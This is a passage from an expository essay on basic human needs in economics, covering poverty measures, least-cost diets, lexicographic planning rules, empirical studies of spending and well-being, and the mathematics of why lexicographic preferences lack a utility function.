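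The Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes with researchers at Oxford, is closer to the economists' picture of needs. It uses ten yes-or-no tests for each household. The two health tests and two education tests each have a weight of one-sixth, and the six tests of living standards, such as electricity and clean water, each have a weight of one-eighteenth. A household is poor if the weights of the tests it fails add up to at least one-third. In October 2025 the publishers counted about 1.1 billion poor people among the 6.3 billion in 109 countries.

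Since a household either passes or fails each test, a surplus in one never makes up for failing another. But the measure still uses weights to combine failures on several tests, so Hicks and Streeten's objection to arbitrary weights still applies. Failing on nutrition counts as much as failing on electricity, housing and cooking fuel together. A household counts as poor if it fails all six tests of living standards, but not if it fails only on nutrition.

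The index does have an advantage over separate national figures because it looks at each household's deprivations together. If 30 percent of people lack clean water and 30 percent lack enough food, the separate figures don't show how many people lack both.

### The cheapest adequate diet

Planners can also set a minimum for each need and look for the cheapest way to meet them all. Suppose that an adult needs at least 2,100 calories and 50 grams of protein a day, and can buy only maize flour and dried beans. In round figures, 100 grams of either food contain 350 calories, but the flour contains 7 grams of protein and the beans contain 23. The flour costs 4 cents per 100 grams and the beans cost 12. If m and b are the amounts of flour and beans, in units of 100 grams, the problem is to make

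4m + 12b

as small as possible, subject to

350m + 350b ≥ 2100 (calories)

7m + 23b ≥ 50 (protein)

with neither m nor b below zero. Mathematicians call this a linear programme, because the cost and the limits are all weighted sums of the amounts.

If only calories mattered, the shopper would buy 600 grams of flour for 24 cents. As Tufts University's *Bibliography of Least Cost Diet Research* (2018) points out, a single requirement reduces the problem to ranking foods by cost. But 600 grams of flour contain only 42 grams of protein. Replacing 100 grams of flour with beans adds 16 grams of protein, so replacing 50 grams supplies the missing 8. The cheapest diet is therefore 550 grams of flour and 50 grams of beans, for 28 cents. Flour alone would also provide enough protein, but it would take 714 grams and cost 28.6 cents. If the price of beans rises to 14 cents per 100 grams, the mixture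 costs 29 cents and flour alone becomes the cheapest diet.

The foods are easy to substitute for each other but the nutrients are not, so a diet with 49 grams of protein is inadequate however many calories it contains. At the original prices, raising the protein minimum by one gram would add half a cent to the cost. This rate of exchange between protein and money follows from the minimums and the market prices, so the planner does not have to choose it. With only 25 cents, no diet meets both minimums, and the planner needs another rule to decide whether people should go short of calories or of protein.

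The American economist George Stigler posed this problem in 1945 with nine nutrients. At 1939 American prices, the cheapest yearly diet for a man was 168 kilograms of wheat flour, 129 of dried beans, 50 of cabbage, 23 of evaporated milk and 10 of spinach. Stigler thought it absurd that anyone should eat this way to have more money for other things.

Allen (2017), in *Absolute Poverty*, agrees about rich countries but argues that the method describes the diets of very poor people fairly well. He calculated the cheapest diets in 20 countries at 2011 prices, using four increasingly demanding sets of requirements.

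| Daily requirements | Average number of foods | Average weight (kg a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 calories | 1 | 131 |
| 2,100 calories, 50 g of protein, 34 g of fat | 2.4 | 200 |
| The same, plus iron and five vitamins | 5 | 344 |
| The same, plus six more vitamins and minerals | 6.4 | 426 |

In eight of the countries, the cheapest source of 1,700 calories was about a cup of vegetable oil a day, which nobody could survive on. Allen chose the third set of requirements, which protects against scurvy, anaemia and other common deficiency diseases. In 1961, people in eleven developing countries ate on average only 14 percent more food by weight than this diet contains. People in the United States, Britain and France ate almost three times as much.

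The close fit for poor countries is weaker evidence than it looks, because Allen chose among the four sets partly by how well they matched what people ate. He describes the exercise as partly estimation. The diets matched less well in their details. Their main grain was correct in eleven of fourteen developing countries, but not in China or India, where the model diets used sorghum and millet while people mostly ate rice and wheat.

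To turn the diet into a poverty line, Allen added fuel, lighting, clothing, soap and three square metres of housing per person, with more fuel and clothing in cold countries. He left out education and medical care. His line for developing countries averaged about 40 percent above the World Bank's line at the time, which was 1.90 dollars a day. His line for the United States was 3.72 dollars, of which rent was 1.76. In the 17 countries with suitable data, using Allen's lines gave about 50 percent more poor people than the World Bank had counted. In Indonesia, it raised the measured poverty rate from 14 to 46 percent. The World Bank raised its line to 3 dollars a day, at 2021 prices, in June 2025, but still bases it on the poverty lines of low-income countries rather than a list of needs.

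Allen says that in his model "necessity displaces desire". Standard theory looks for the cheapest way to reach a given level of utility, whereas Allen looks for the cheapest way to meet a separate minimum for each nutrient. But these minimums can also be combined into one number, the smallest ratio of what a diet supplies to what a person needs. A diet is adequate exactly when this number is at least 1. For 600 grams of flour, the ratios are 1 for calories and 0.84 for protein, so the number is 0.84. Allen's model differs from the standard one in that it leaves out taste.

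### Do planners know what people need?

The economist Amartya Sen criticised the basic-needs approach in the early 1980s for focusing on commodities, because people differ in what they can do with the same goods. A diet that keeps one person healthy may leave a pregnant woman, a heavy labourer or someone with intestinal parasites undernourished. Sen proposed that planners look instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of their community.

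This is a fair criticism of the ILO's definition, which lists goods and services. It applies less well to Streeten and colleagues, who noted that extra food may do little for people whose illnesses keep them from absorbing it. They preferred measuring results, such as life expectancy, to measuring inputs, such as the number of doctors. They also pointed out that a well-run prison could provide the whole basket of goods without meeting its inmates' needs for self-determination and a sense of purpose.

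Later theorists of need built the distinction into their definitions. In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Doyal and Gough identify two basic needs, physical health and the autonomy to make informed choices. They place eleven intermediate needs below these, including adequate food and water, protective housing, security in childhood and basic education. The goods that meet an intermediate need, which they call satisfiers, vary between cultures. Rice and maize, for example, are both satisfiers of the need for food.

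In *Human Scale Development* (1991), the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef defines needs differently and lists nine: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. He counts food and housing as satisfiers of subsistence and protection, not as needs. A satisfier can serve several needs, as breastfeeding gives a baby food, protection and affection. It can also meet one need at the expense of others, as an authoritarian family may provide protection while stifling freedom. Max-Neef puts subsistence first but otherwise rejects any ranking, so none of the other eight needs has strict priority over another, even though meeting one cannot make up for neglecting another.

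The distinction also helps answer the charge of paternalism, that planners impose their own idea of a good life on the poor. If only the satisfiers vary, experts can establish that people need a certain amount of protein and let them decide how to get it. Doyal and Gough want planners to combine expert knowledge with the experience of the people concerned, and Max-Neef held workshops where communities worked out their own satisfiers. Streeten and colleagues add that people in rich countries already let doctors and teachers make many decisions for them.

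These replies work best where people agree about the need and differ only about how to meet it. But a family that buys polished rice because it tastes better is choosing pleasure over some nutrition. Allen partly avoids this conflict by using his diet only to set an income, which people are free to spend on sugar or spices even if they then eat slightly less well.

Critics also object that the thresholds are arbitrary. Doyal and Gough answer that each one should be the smallest amount that produces the best attainable level of health and autonomy, so setting it is an empirical question. For some nutrients, however, the evidence supports more than one threshold. Allen reports that pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin, becomes widespread among men who get less than 7 milligrams a day. The World Health Organization recommends 21 milligrams because it contributes to better health. Medical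 research can establish the effects of each amount, but planners still have to decide which outcome is good enough.

An arbitrary threshold matters most when a planner considers only which side of it people fall on. Suppose a planner has 100 dollars to give away, ten people are each 10 dollars below the poverty line, and an eleventh is 100 dollars below. To minimise the number of poor people, the planner would give 10 dollars to each of the ten and nothing to the poorest person. Sen proposed a poverty measure that gives more weight to people who are further below the line, which reduces the incentive to pass over the poorest. The exact position of the line then matters less, but the planner again needs weights.

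The most difficult case is a person whose need absorbs every available resource. The economist Kenneth Arrow raised it in 1973 as an objection to John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst-off. If some patients remain the worst-off whatever doctors do, and each further treatment helps them a little, the principle requires spending everything on them. Satiability limits people's claims only if they can reach the threshold. Doyal and Gough restrict everyone's claims to what is feasible, but a feasible treatment can still cost as much as feeding a town. A planner who wants to refuse such a treatment has to let one person's gain outweigh another's loss, at least within the same kind of need.

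### Food before art classes

In *Lexitarian Population Ethics*, Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa (2026) propose a rule that permits this. A planner sorts needs into classes and scores how well each person's needs are met. The planner first adds up everyone's scores in the most basic class and chooses the policy with the higher total. The planner compares totals in the next class only if the first totals tie. The rule is called lexitarian because it puts utilitarian sums in a lexicographic order.

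In their example, health and nutrition are in one class, and self-expression is in a lower one. A planner may then give some people somewhat less food in order to give medicine to the sick, but not in order to provide art classes. Suppose 950 people in a town have enough to eat, and the planner's score for nutrition is the number of such people. The planner will accept a reform that gives 20 more people enough to eat but leaves 10 others without enough. The planner will reject a reform that gives 500 people art classes but leaves one more person hungry.

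Rusonik and colleagues contrast the lexitarian rule with the rule that always favours the worst-off person. If the poorest person lives on 400 grams of rice a day, the worst-off rule forbids cutting the ration to 390 grams, even to feed millions of others. The lexitarian rule allows the cut. It likewise lets the planner refuse a ruinously expensive treatment when the money could do more for other people's health.

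The rule follows from four axioms. A "position" describes how someone lives, or how far one of that person's needs is met, and a "profile" records how many people are in each position.

- Weak order: the planner can compare any two profiles, and the comparisons are consistent, so that if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Union: adding the same group of people to both profiles does not change their order.
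- Monotonicity: any population is at least as good as none, so the planner never judges a life not worth living.
- Restricted Archimedeanity: if all the positions involved are comparable, enough repetitions of any improvement outweigh any fixed loss.

Two positions are comparable if having enough people in either one is at least as good as having one person in the other. The paper proves that a planner satisfies all four axioms exactly when it follows a lexitarian rule. The union axiom applies McCulloch's assumption about sets of wants to groups of people. The last axiom limits the Archimedean principle to positions within the same class. The scores in each class are fixed except for their unit of measurement, and there is no exchange rate between classes.

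Planners can also use the definition of comparability to decide whether education belongs in the same class as food. Rusonik and colleagues suggest asking whether there is any number of children whose loss of education would be worse than one child going hungry. Someone who answers "a million" gives food much more weight than education, but not strict priority over it.

The authors call the assumption that a planner can compare everything "notoriously problematic", but defend it by arguing that governments have to decide anyway. They also concede that the line between needs and wants is blurred, since a cold beer on a hot day both gives pleasure and relieves thirst. They would rely on a society's consensus about which needs count, partly to limit the planner's power. People agree about whether dinner and private jets are needs, but the authors expect them to disagree about opera.

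The result also depends on how the planner describes people. Suppose each position describes a whole person, and well-fed people form a higher class than starving people. If the planner scores a well-fed life at 10 and a well-fed life with a trip into space at 11, eleven space trips outweigh letting one well-fed person starve. To prevent this, the planner has to score food and space travel separately, so that each person appears once under each need. But then the planner cannot take into account whether the same people miss out on more than one need, which the household data in the Multidimensional Poverty Index show.

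Rusonik and colleagues also ask whether the lower classes of needs would ever affect a real decision, since two budgets will almost never tie exactly on health and nutrition. They reply that governments can measure needs only roughly, and could pay for opera with sums too small to make a noticeable difference to anything more basic. But small differences add up. A government that ignores any increase in hunger of fewer than ten people would approve three arts programmes one at a time if each left nine more people hungry, but would reject them as a package. This inconsistency violates the first axiom. Allowing for risk makes ties even rarer, because even a tiny change in the chance of hunger would outweigh any amount of art.

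Thresholds are a better way to create ties. The paper suggests that the highest class could record only whether each person has enough. Once everyone does, money can go to opera. This requires needs that are satiable and a country rich enough to meet them. Gough concedes that health care may not be satiable. If a larger health budget can always save someone, and health has strict priority, a lexitarian government will never pay for an opera house.

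## Do people act as if their needs were ranked and satiable?

A planner can rank other people's needs even if those people don't rank them the same way. Georgescu-Roegen, Drakopoulos and others made the stronger claim that people's own choices follow a ranking, and economists can check this against what people buy.

If a need is satiable, a household that grows richer will buy more of what meets it only until it reaches the threshold. If food has strict priority over films, a household short of food will spend nothing on films, whereas one that merely gives food a heavy weight will spend most but not all of its money on food while it is hungry. Non-substitutability is harder to observe in shops, because a purchase does not show whether the buyer was making up for a lack of something else. Most of the evidence on it comes from surveys.

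### What richer households buy

In 1857 the German statistician Ernst Engel found that the poorer a family was, the larger the share of its budget it spent on food. Economists now call a graph of spending on one category against income an Engel curve. They describe its steepness with an elasticity, the percentage by which spending on the category rises when total spending rises by 1 percent. If a household was short of food and gave it strict priority, the elasticity for food would be 1, because the household would spend all its money on food. If it had enough food and no interest in better food, the elasticity would be 0.

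Estimates for poor people lie in between. In *The Economic Lives of the Poor*, Banerjee and Duflo (2007) report an elasticity of about two-thirds for the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1983 and about a quarter for the poorest Brazilians. Even extremely poor people spend only about half of any extra food money on more calories, and the other half on calories that cost more and presumably taste better. At the Indian rate, a family whose total spending doubled would spend about 59 percent more on food but eat only about 26 percent more calories.

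Calories therefore level off faster than spending on food, as they should if hunger is satiable and the wish for tastier food is less so. But these figures show no sign of a threshold. A single threshold would make the elasticity drop from 1 to 0, whereas in Maharashtra it was much the same for the poorest and richest people in the sample, although none of them were very rich. People need different amounts of food, so averaging over them could smooth out the drop. But averaging could not explain the behaviour of the poorest tenth, who ate slightly less than 1,400 calories a day. If food took 70 percent of their budget, as it did in India as a whole that year, they spent a little under half of each extra rupee on food.

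A table in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides covers rural households living on less than a dollar a day per person in five places. It lists their spending on several categories as percentages of total consumption.

| Place | Food | Alcohol and tobacco | Education | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papua New Guinea | 78.2 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Indonesia | 66.1 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 64.4 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
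| Udaipur, India | 56.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Mexico | 49.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 0.0 |

The small shares for education do not show that parents rank it low, because most of these children attend free public schools. Households do put off some other purchases until their incomes are higher. In rural Côte d'Ivoire, 14 percent of households living on less than a dollar a day owned a television, and 45 percent of those living on less than two dollars did. That fits a ranking of wants, but a television is also a single large purchase that a poor family has to save for, and some villages have no signal.

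### Hungry households that pay for festivals

Banerjee and Duflo draw on a survey of 100 hamlets in Udaipur, a poor district of Rajasthan, in 2002 and 2003. Among extremely poor households, 43 percent had gone short of food during the year. In 37 percent, adults had at some point gone a whole day without food. Yet more than 99 percent had paid for a wedding, a funeral or a religious festival that year, so at least 42 percent had done so in a year when they went short of food. The median household spent a tenth of its budget on such events. A typical household could have spent up to 30 percent more on food by giving up festivals, alcohol and tobacco.

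A defender of strict priority could reply in several ways. The festival and the hunger may have come months apart, and poor people often have nowhere safe to keep savings. Household totals do not show who went hungry and who smoked, and a smoker may be addicted and regret the expense. A wedding may also meet a need, such as participation, which is on Max-Neef's list. This last reply keeps the idea that people meet needs before they buy luxuries, but it gives up ranking food above other needs.

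These replies all work less well for food choices. In the Maharashtra data, millet was by far the cheapest grain per calorie, but poor people spent about a fifth of their grain money on rice, which cost more than twice as much per calorie. They also spent almost 7 percent of their whole budget on sugar. They made these choices during ordinary shopping, so difficulty saving cannot explain them.

A defender of the view that needs are ranked and satiable can say that the threshold is lower than nutritionists think. Perhaps people put calories first only until they no longer feel hungry, and then turn to taste. Banerjee and Duflo note that Indians were eating fewer calories over time even as the share of spending on food fell, possibly because their work had become less physically demanding. If so, they also needed less food.

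### Rice vouchers in Hunan

Jensen and Miller (2008), in *Giffen Behavior and Subsistence Consumption*, ran an experiment that comes closer to testing for a threshold. They studied 1,300 poor urban households in the Chinese provinces of Hunan, where the staple is rice, and Gansu, where it is wheat. From June to October 2006, randomly chosen households received vouchers that cut the price of their staple by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 yuan per 500 grams. Before the subsidy, rice in Hunan had cost about 1.2 yuan for the same amount. A control group received no vouchers. Interviewers recorded what everyone had eaten the previous day, once before, once during and once after the subsidy.

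People usually buy more of something when it becomes cheaper. Jensen and Miller expected the opposite, which economists call Giffen behaviour, from households that could only just afford a minimum number of calories. Like the buyer of margarine and butter in Georgescu-Roegen's example, such a household would spend the money it saved on cheaper rice on tastier food, such as meat, and would then need less rice. They expected households too poor to reach the minimum to buy more rice when it became cheaper, because these households eat little else. They also expected better-off households to buy more, because they no longer have to worry about calories.

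Researchers cannot observe anyone's minimum directly, because it varies with age, weight, health and work. Jensen and Miller therefore sorted households by the share of calories they got from rice before the experiment. They set the dividing line at 80 percent, because rice would supply roughly that share of the calories in the cheapest adequate diet of rice and bean curd.

| Households in Hunan | Change in rice eaten when its price rises by 1 percent |
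|---|---|
| All households | +0.24 percent |
| 80 percent of calories or less from rice | +0.47 percent |
| Between 60 and 80 percent | +0.64 percent |
| More than 80 percent | −0.59 percent |

The first figure is only weakly significant, but the other three are clearly different from zero. A voucher worth 0.2 yuan led the second group to eat 8 or 9 percent less rice. Among households that had been eating at least 50 grams of meat per person a day, a 1 percent rise in the price of rice cut meat consumption by 1.13 percent. The effect on rice also turned negative among households with the lowest rice shares, as the model implies. The evidence was weaker in Gansu, which Jensen and Miller attribute partly to how little meat people there could give up.

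Jensen and Miller write that people near subsistence act as if they maximised taste subject to a minimum number of calories, which is what a thresholded lexicographic ordering with calories first would imply. In their own model, however, these consumers still trade calories for taste, at a rate that strongly favours calories, and an ordinary utility function can represent that. The experiment shows that behaviour changes sharply around subsistence, but it cannot distinguish people who would give up calories only for a very large gain in taste from people who would not give them up at all.

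People in the Hunan sample ate an average of 1,805 calories a day. One yuan bought 1,399 calories of rice but only 331 of pork, so many households could have eaten considerably more calories by replacing meat with rice. If they were protecting a minimum calorie intake, it was probably lower than the 2,100 calories in Allen's model diets, though the average includes children, who need less. Researchers have to set the minimum in advance to test strict priority, because if they infer it from the point at which people start to buy meat, no one can violate it.

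### Do people meet their needs in order?

Spending data provide little evidence about needs such as respect or friendship. The psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed in 1943 that people are driven first by bodily needs, then by safety, love and esteem, and finally by self-actualisation, the full use of their abilities. Louis Tay and Ed Diener tested a version of this theory in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), using Gallup interviews with about 61,000 people in 123 countries. The interviews covered food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery and autonomy, as well as how people rated their lives and how they had recently felt.

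Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that Maslow's theory was largely correct, because meeting the needs it describes went with greater happiness worldwide. But people could report good relationships and self-actualisation even if they had not fully met their needs for food and safety. Each need also contributed to well-being largely independently of whether the others were met. If basic needs had strict priority in determining well-being, friendship would make no difference to the well-being of hungry people.

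This independence is also evidence against one form of non-substitutability, because if each need adds its own amount to people's rating of their lives, more respect can offset less food in the total. Tay and Diener found, however, that food and shelter mattered most for how people rated their lives as a whole, while social support and respect mattered most for whether they had enjoyed themselves. A single score combining these two kinds of well-being could stay the same while one rose and the other fell. All these results are correlations between survey answers, and cheerful people may have been more willing to say that others respected them.

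Another group of studies looks for a common order in what households own. Suppose that every household acquires a refrigerator, a washing machine, a computer and a car in that order. Of the 16 possible combinations, only five will then occur: nothing, the refrigerator alone, the first two goods, the first three, and all four. Deutsch and several co-authors have used a method that Jacob Paroush developed in the 1960s to measure how closely real households come to such a pattern. For each household, the researcher counts the fewest changes that would turn its possessions into one of the five combinations. A household with only a refrigerator and a car needs one change, the removal of the car. The coefficient of reproducibility is

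R = 1 − (total number of changes) / (number of households × number of goods)

The researcher calculates R for every possible order of the goods (24 orders for four goods) and keeps the order with the highest R. If that R is 1, all households fit the same order.

A high R is weaker evidence of ranked needs than it seems. If a coin toss decided whether each household owned each of the four goods, R would still be about 0.80 for any order, because few combinations of goods are more than one change away from fitting the order. Households may also buy a good early because it is cheap rather than because it meets a more basic need.

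Families can also reveal an order when they run short of money. Deutsch, Guio and colleagues (2015) found in *Material Deprivation in Europe* that holidays away from home were among the first things people went without, and a second pair of shoes was among the last. This order matches most people's idea of what is basic, but it is weak evidence for strict priority, since giving up a holiday also saves much more money than giving up shoes. Even a perfect order of acquisition would not establish strict priority, because two lesser wants together can still outweigh the one that people satisfy first, as in McCulloch's example.

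### People who refuse to trade

People who give one need strict priority over another would refuse some trades at any price, and some economists have asked about such trades directly. In a contingent valuation survey, respondents say how much they would pay to protect, say, a wetland, or how much compensation they would accept for losing it. In *Preferences, Information and Biodiversity Preservation*, Clive Spash and Nick Hanley (1995) found that about a quarter of their respondents refused to trade nature for money in a way that suggested lexicographic preferences.

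A refusal can have other causes. Some people object to the question, perhaps because they think polluters should pay or the government would waste the money. Others find the questions tiring and simplify them, for example by always choosing the clinic with the shorter waiting time, whatever its price. The sums on offer may also be too small. If a survey offers at most $50 in compensation, someone who would accept $500 gives the same answers as someone who would refuse any amount.

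Follow-up questions can separate some of these cases. *Ethical Beliefs and Behaviour in Contingent Valuation Surveys* (Hanley and Milne, 1996) reports that almost everyone surveyed said wildlife and landscapes had a right to protection. Only about half still agreed if protection would cost jobs or money, and only about a fifth if it would take a quarter of their own income. Most of the people who had seemed to hold an absolute principle therefore stopped agreeing with it when the cost was high enough. *Causes and Consequences of Lexicographic Choices in Stated Choice Studies* (Sælensminde, 2006) reports that choosing on a single criterion was related to respondents' education, which suggests that some of them were simplifying a difficult task.

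The share of refusals that are protests or simplifications is not settled, because it depends on the sums offered and the follow-up questions. The fifth who said they would give up a quarter of their income are better evidence of strict priority than the first answers, but nobody asked them to pay. Many people who refuse to put a price on a wetland are also expressing a duty towards nature rather than ranking their own needs, so their answers cannot show how they would choose between food and films.

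### Does well-being stop rising with income?

Drakopoulos hoped to use ranked needs to explain findings such as Japan's after the Second World War, when incomes rose almost fivefold but average reported well-being did not improve. Researchers have since looked for an income above which extra money stops mattering.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported one in 2010. They used more than 450,000 answers to a daily American survey, which asked people whether they had felt happy, worried or sad for much of the previous day. Average emotional well-being rose with household income up to about 75,000 dollars a year and then levelled off. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. He had prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones at random moments and collected about 1.7 million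 reports of how they felt on a continuous scale. Average well-being rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income:

W = a + b ln(y)

Here W is well-being, y is income, and a and b are constants. Each doubling of income adds the same amount, b ln 2, so moving from 20,000 to 40,000 dollars adds as much as moving from 100,000 to 200,000. An extra dollar adds about b/y, so it is worth ten times as much to someone with 20,000 dollars as to someone with 200,000. Plotted against income in dollars, the curve keeps getting flatter but never stops rising.

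The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) and found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope of happiness against log income was 1.90 below 100,000 dollars and 0.34 above, and the slope above was not significantly different from zero. At the 30th percentile the two slopes were almost the same, 1.33 and 1.21, and at the 85th percentile happiness rose faster above 100,000 dollars than below. The earlier survey had missed the continued rise among happier people because most people gave the happiest possible answers to its yes-or-no questions, so it could measure degrees of unhappiness but not of happiness.

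Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the unhappiness remaining at high incomes comes from things such as bereavement, heartbreak and depression, which money does not relieve. This would be a case of non-substitutability, but they did not test the explanation. The differences in happiness between income levels are all small. Median happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of 250,000 dollars than at 15,000.

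They had fixed the dividing line at 100,000 dollars. Bennedsen (2024), in a paper with the same main title, *Income and emotional well-being*, estimated its position from the data instead and found that well-being was flat above about 200,000 dollars. He calls this some evidence for a plateau and asks for more research. Killingsworth (2024), in *Money and Happiness*, then compared his American sample with two groups of 49 and 2,129 wealthy people and found them substantially happier than people with high incomes. That makes a plateau at 200,000 dollars less likely, though unmeasured differences between the wealthy and everyone else could also explain the gap.

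Researchers also disagree about whether satisfaction with life as a whole stops rising with income. *Subjective well-being, happiness and income*, a study on the French statistics office's website, puts the satiation point at 30,000 euros in France, 40,000 in Germany and 45,000 in Britain, and finds only partial satiation in the United States, at 80,000. But in *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, algorithms free to fit a curve of any shape to German, British and American data followed the logarithmic one. The World Economic Forum (2018) reported on another study that found a satiation point in every region, highest in Australia and New Zealand and lowest in Latin America and the Caribbean, after adjusting for prices. If these points marked the cost of meeting bodily needs, they should not differ so much between regions.

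Some effects of income may reverse as income rises. In *Higher income is associated with greater life satisfaction, and more stress*, Akkiraju and Rao (2025) analysed answers from 2.05 million American adults between 2008 and 2017. The share who had felt stressed the previous day fell as household income rose to about $63,000, then increased. The survey recorded income only in broad bands, so the exact figure depends on the curve they fitted. The turning point seemed to come at lower incomes for people who had been able to afford food, shelter and health care. Akkiraju and Rao suspect that affluent lifestyles cause the additional stress.

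Each need could be satiable even if well-being never stops rising with income, because in Georgescu-Roegen's theory another want always follows the one just satisfied. In the early 1930s, John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only if meeting them makes them superior to others (quoted in Pettini 2014, *Beyond Non-Satiation*). He thought people may soon satisfy their absolute needs, but that relative needs may be insatiable because the standard rises along with everyone's income.

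*Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) suggests that relative position matters a great deal. It uses data on more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. In 80 percent of the countries, well-being was more closely related to people's rank in the national income distribution than to the amount they earned. The link between rank and well-being was over three times as strong in the most materialistic countries as in the least, and about 80 percent weaker where civic engagement was highest. A person who has had enough to eat for years can still gain from moving up a rank, so income is a poor measure of whether needs are satiable.

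### Satiable needs with unequal weights

The evidence that needs can be satiated is strongest for bodily needs, where researchers can count calories as well as money. It is much weaker for income, and there is little evidence either way for needs such as respect. Physiology strongly supports the claim that one need can't substitute for another, since no amount of rice relieves thirst. But people's overall ratings of their lives behave more like a sum, in which meeting one need can offset a shortfall in another.

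Strict priority has the least support. People tend to secure food and shelter first, and some poor households protect a minimum number of calories so firmly that they eat less rice when it becomes cheaper. But people who are short of food also pay for weddings, tobacco and sugar, and most people who say nature has no price change their answer as the cost rises. A large but finite weight on basic needs fits this behaviour better than strict priority, unless the threshold for meeting those needs is so low that almost everyone in these studies had already reached it.

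## When can a single number represent ranked needs?

Few people seem to give their needs strict priority, but a planner can adopt it as a rule, and an engineer may want a machine to follow it. Whether one number can express this rule is a mathematical question, simplest when every outcome is certain. The household then knows how much water, food and films each bundle contains, and a utility function only has to give the better of any two bundles the higher number. Any rescaling that keeps the numbers in the same order works equally well, as Fishburn notes in *Ordinal measurement*.

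This requirement is so weak that some authors have assumed a utility function always exists. Varma (1989) criticises finance textbooks for this assumption in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*. Fama and Miller, for example, assert that a utility function exists if people can compare any two options and their comparisons are consistent, or transitive. A lexicographic ordering meets both conditions but can still lack a utility function.

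### Debreu's proof

Debreu's 1954 paper was mainly about the conditions under which a utility function exists. Suppes (1955) mentions the lexicographic counterexample in only one bracketed sentence of *Decision Processes*, a review of the book that contained Debreu's paper.

Suppose the household puts water strictly before films and can have any amount of water, including fractions of a litre. In *Utility Maximization 2*, Dean assumes that a utility function u represents these preferences and derives a contradiction in four steps. The proof needs only two amounts of films, one hour and two hours.

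1. Each amount of water needs its own interval of utility numbers. With 50 litres, two hours of films are better than one, so u(50, 2) is greater than u(50, 1), and there is a gap between them. The same is true of every other amount of water.
2. These intervals cannot overlap. Since 50.001 litres with one hour is better than 50 litres with two, the whole interval for 50.001 litres lies above the whole interval for 50.
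3. Each interval contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, because there is a fraction between any two different numbers. As the intervals do not overlap, different amounts of water have different fractions.
4. There are too few fractions. It is possible to list all the positive fractions by starting with those whose top and bottom add up to 2, then 3, then 4, and so on: 1/1, 1/2, 2/1, 1/3, and so on. Negative fractions can alternate with them. But no list contains every amount of water. Take any list of amounts below one litre, written as decimals, and construct a new amount that differs from the first in its first decimal place, from the second in its second place, and so on, using only the digits 4 and 5. The new amount is not on the list.

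A collection is countable if its members can be put on a list, even an endless one. The fractions are countable but the amounts of water are not, so u cannot exist.

Uncountably many gaps are a problem because only countably many can fit on a line, however small they are. Infinitely many can still fit, as gaps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do between 0 and 1.

Even preferences over a single quantity can lack a utility function. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, gives an example, and a room's temperature works the same way. Suppose a household wants the room as close as possible to 20 degrees and, when two temperatures are equally close, prefers the warmer one. It then prefers 20.3 degrees to 19.7, and prefers both to 20.4. Each distance from 20 degrees would need its own separate interval of utility values, and the real line can't hold that many, so there is no utility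 function.

Some rankings have utility functions even though they never treat two different bundles as equally good, as Mandler (2020) shows in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*. The absence of ties therefore doesn't explain why a lexicographic ordering has no utility function, although textbooks often say it does, on the grounds that every point of a plane would need a different number. For example, suppose the household records its water as a share of a full tank and its food as a share of a full cupboard. It compares the first decimal place of water, then the first of food, then the second of water, and so on. Alternating the digits in the same order gives every bundle a different utility and ranks the bundles correctly. A bundle with 0.47 of a tank and 0.82 of a cupboard has a utility of 0.4872. But this household does not give water strict priority, since it prefers 0.41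 of a tank with 0.90 of a cupboard, at 0.4910, to 0.47 of a tank with 0.10 of a cupboard, at 0.4170.

### A list of benchmarks

If people can compare all the options and their comparisons are transitive, a utility function exists exactly when there is a list of benchmark bundles such that, whenever one bundle is better than another, some benchmark lies between them or ties with one of them. The list may be infinite, and mathematicians call it a countable order-dense subset. This general condition goes back to the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff and to Debreu. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) calls it Debreu separability.

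The list is enough to give each bundle a single number. For the nth benchmark, a bundle gets 2/2ⁿ points if it is better than the benchmark, 1/2ⁿ if it ties and nothing if it is worse, and its number is the total of these points. The better of two bundles has the higher total because it never scores less on any benchmark and scores more on the benchmark between them. Mandler uses a similar three-way score in a more general proof.

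Fishburn regrets that the condition "does not have a simple, intuitive interpretation", but an example shows how strict priority violates it. Only a bundle with exactly 50 litres of water can rank between 50 litres with one hour of films and 50 litres with two hours of films. Every amount of water therefore needs its own benchmark, and no list can include them all.

Economists usually assume that someone who prefers one bundle to another will still prefer it after any small enough change to either. Debreu proved that this assumption guarantees a utility function. The lexicographic household violates it. The household prefers 100 litres of water with five hours of films to 100 litres with none, but adding any extra water to the second bundle, however little, reverses the preference. Some rankings that violate the assumption still have utility functions.

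### Satiable and non-substitutable needs

For a satiable need, a utility function only has to go flat at the threshold, as the engineer's original points system does. If w is litres of water and x is hours of films, the part of that system that covers them is

min(w, 100) + 15x.

For non-substitutable needs, the function can take the level of the worse-met need, just as a diet's smallest ratio of supply to need showed whether it was adequate. If m is the number of meals, this is

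min(w/100, m/40).

To make both needs satiable as well, an engineer can cap the score at 1.

A drawback of the minimum is that it ignores every need except the worst met. With 50 litres of water, the household scores 0.5 whether it has 20 meals or 40. Letting the better-met need break ties would rank 40 meals above 20, but no utility function could represent that ranking. Each level of the minimum would contain bundles that the tie-break ranks differently, so each level would need its own interval of utility values.

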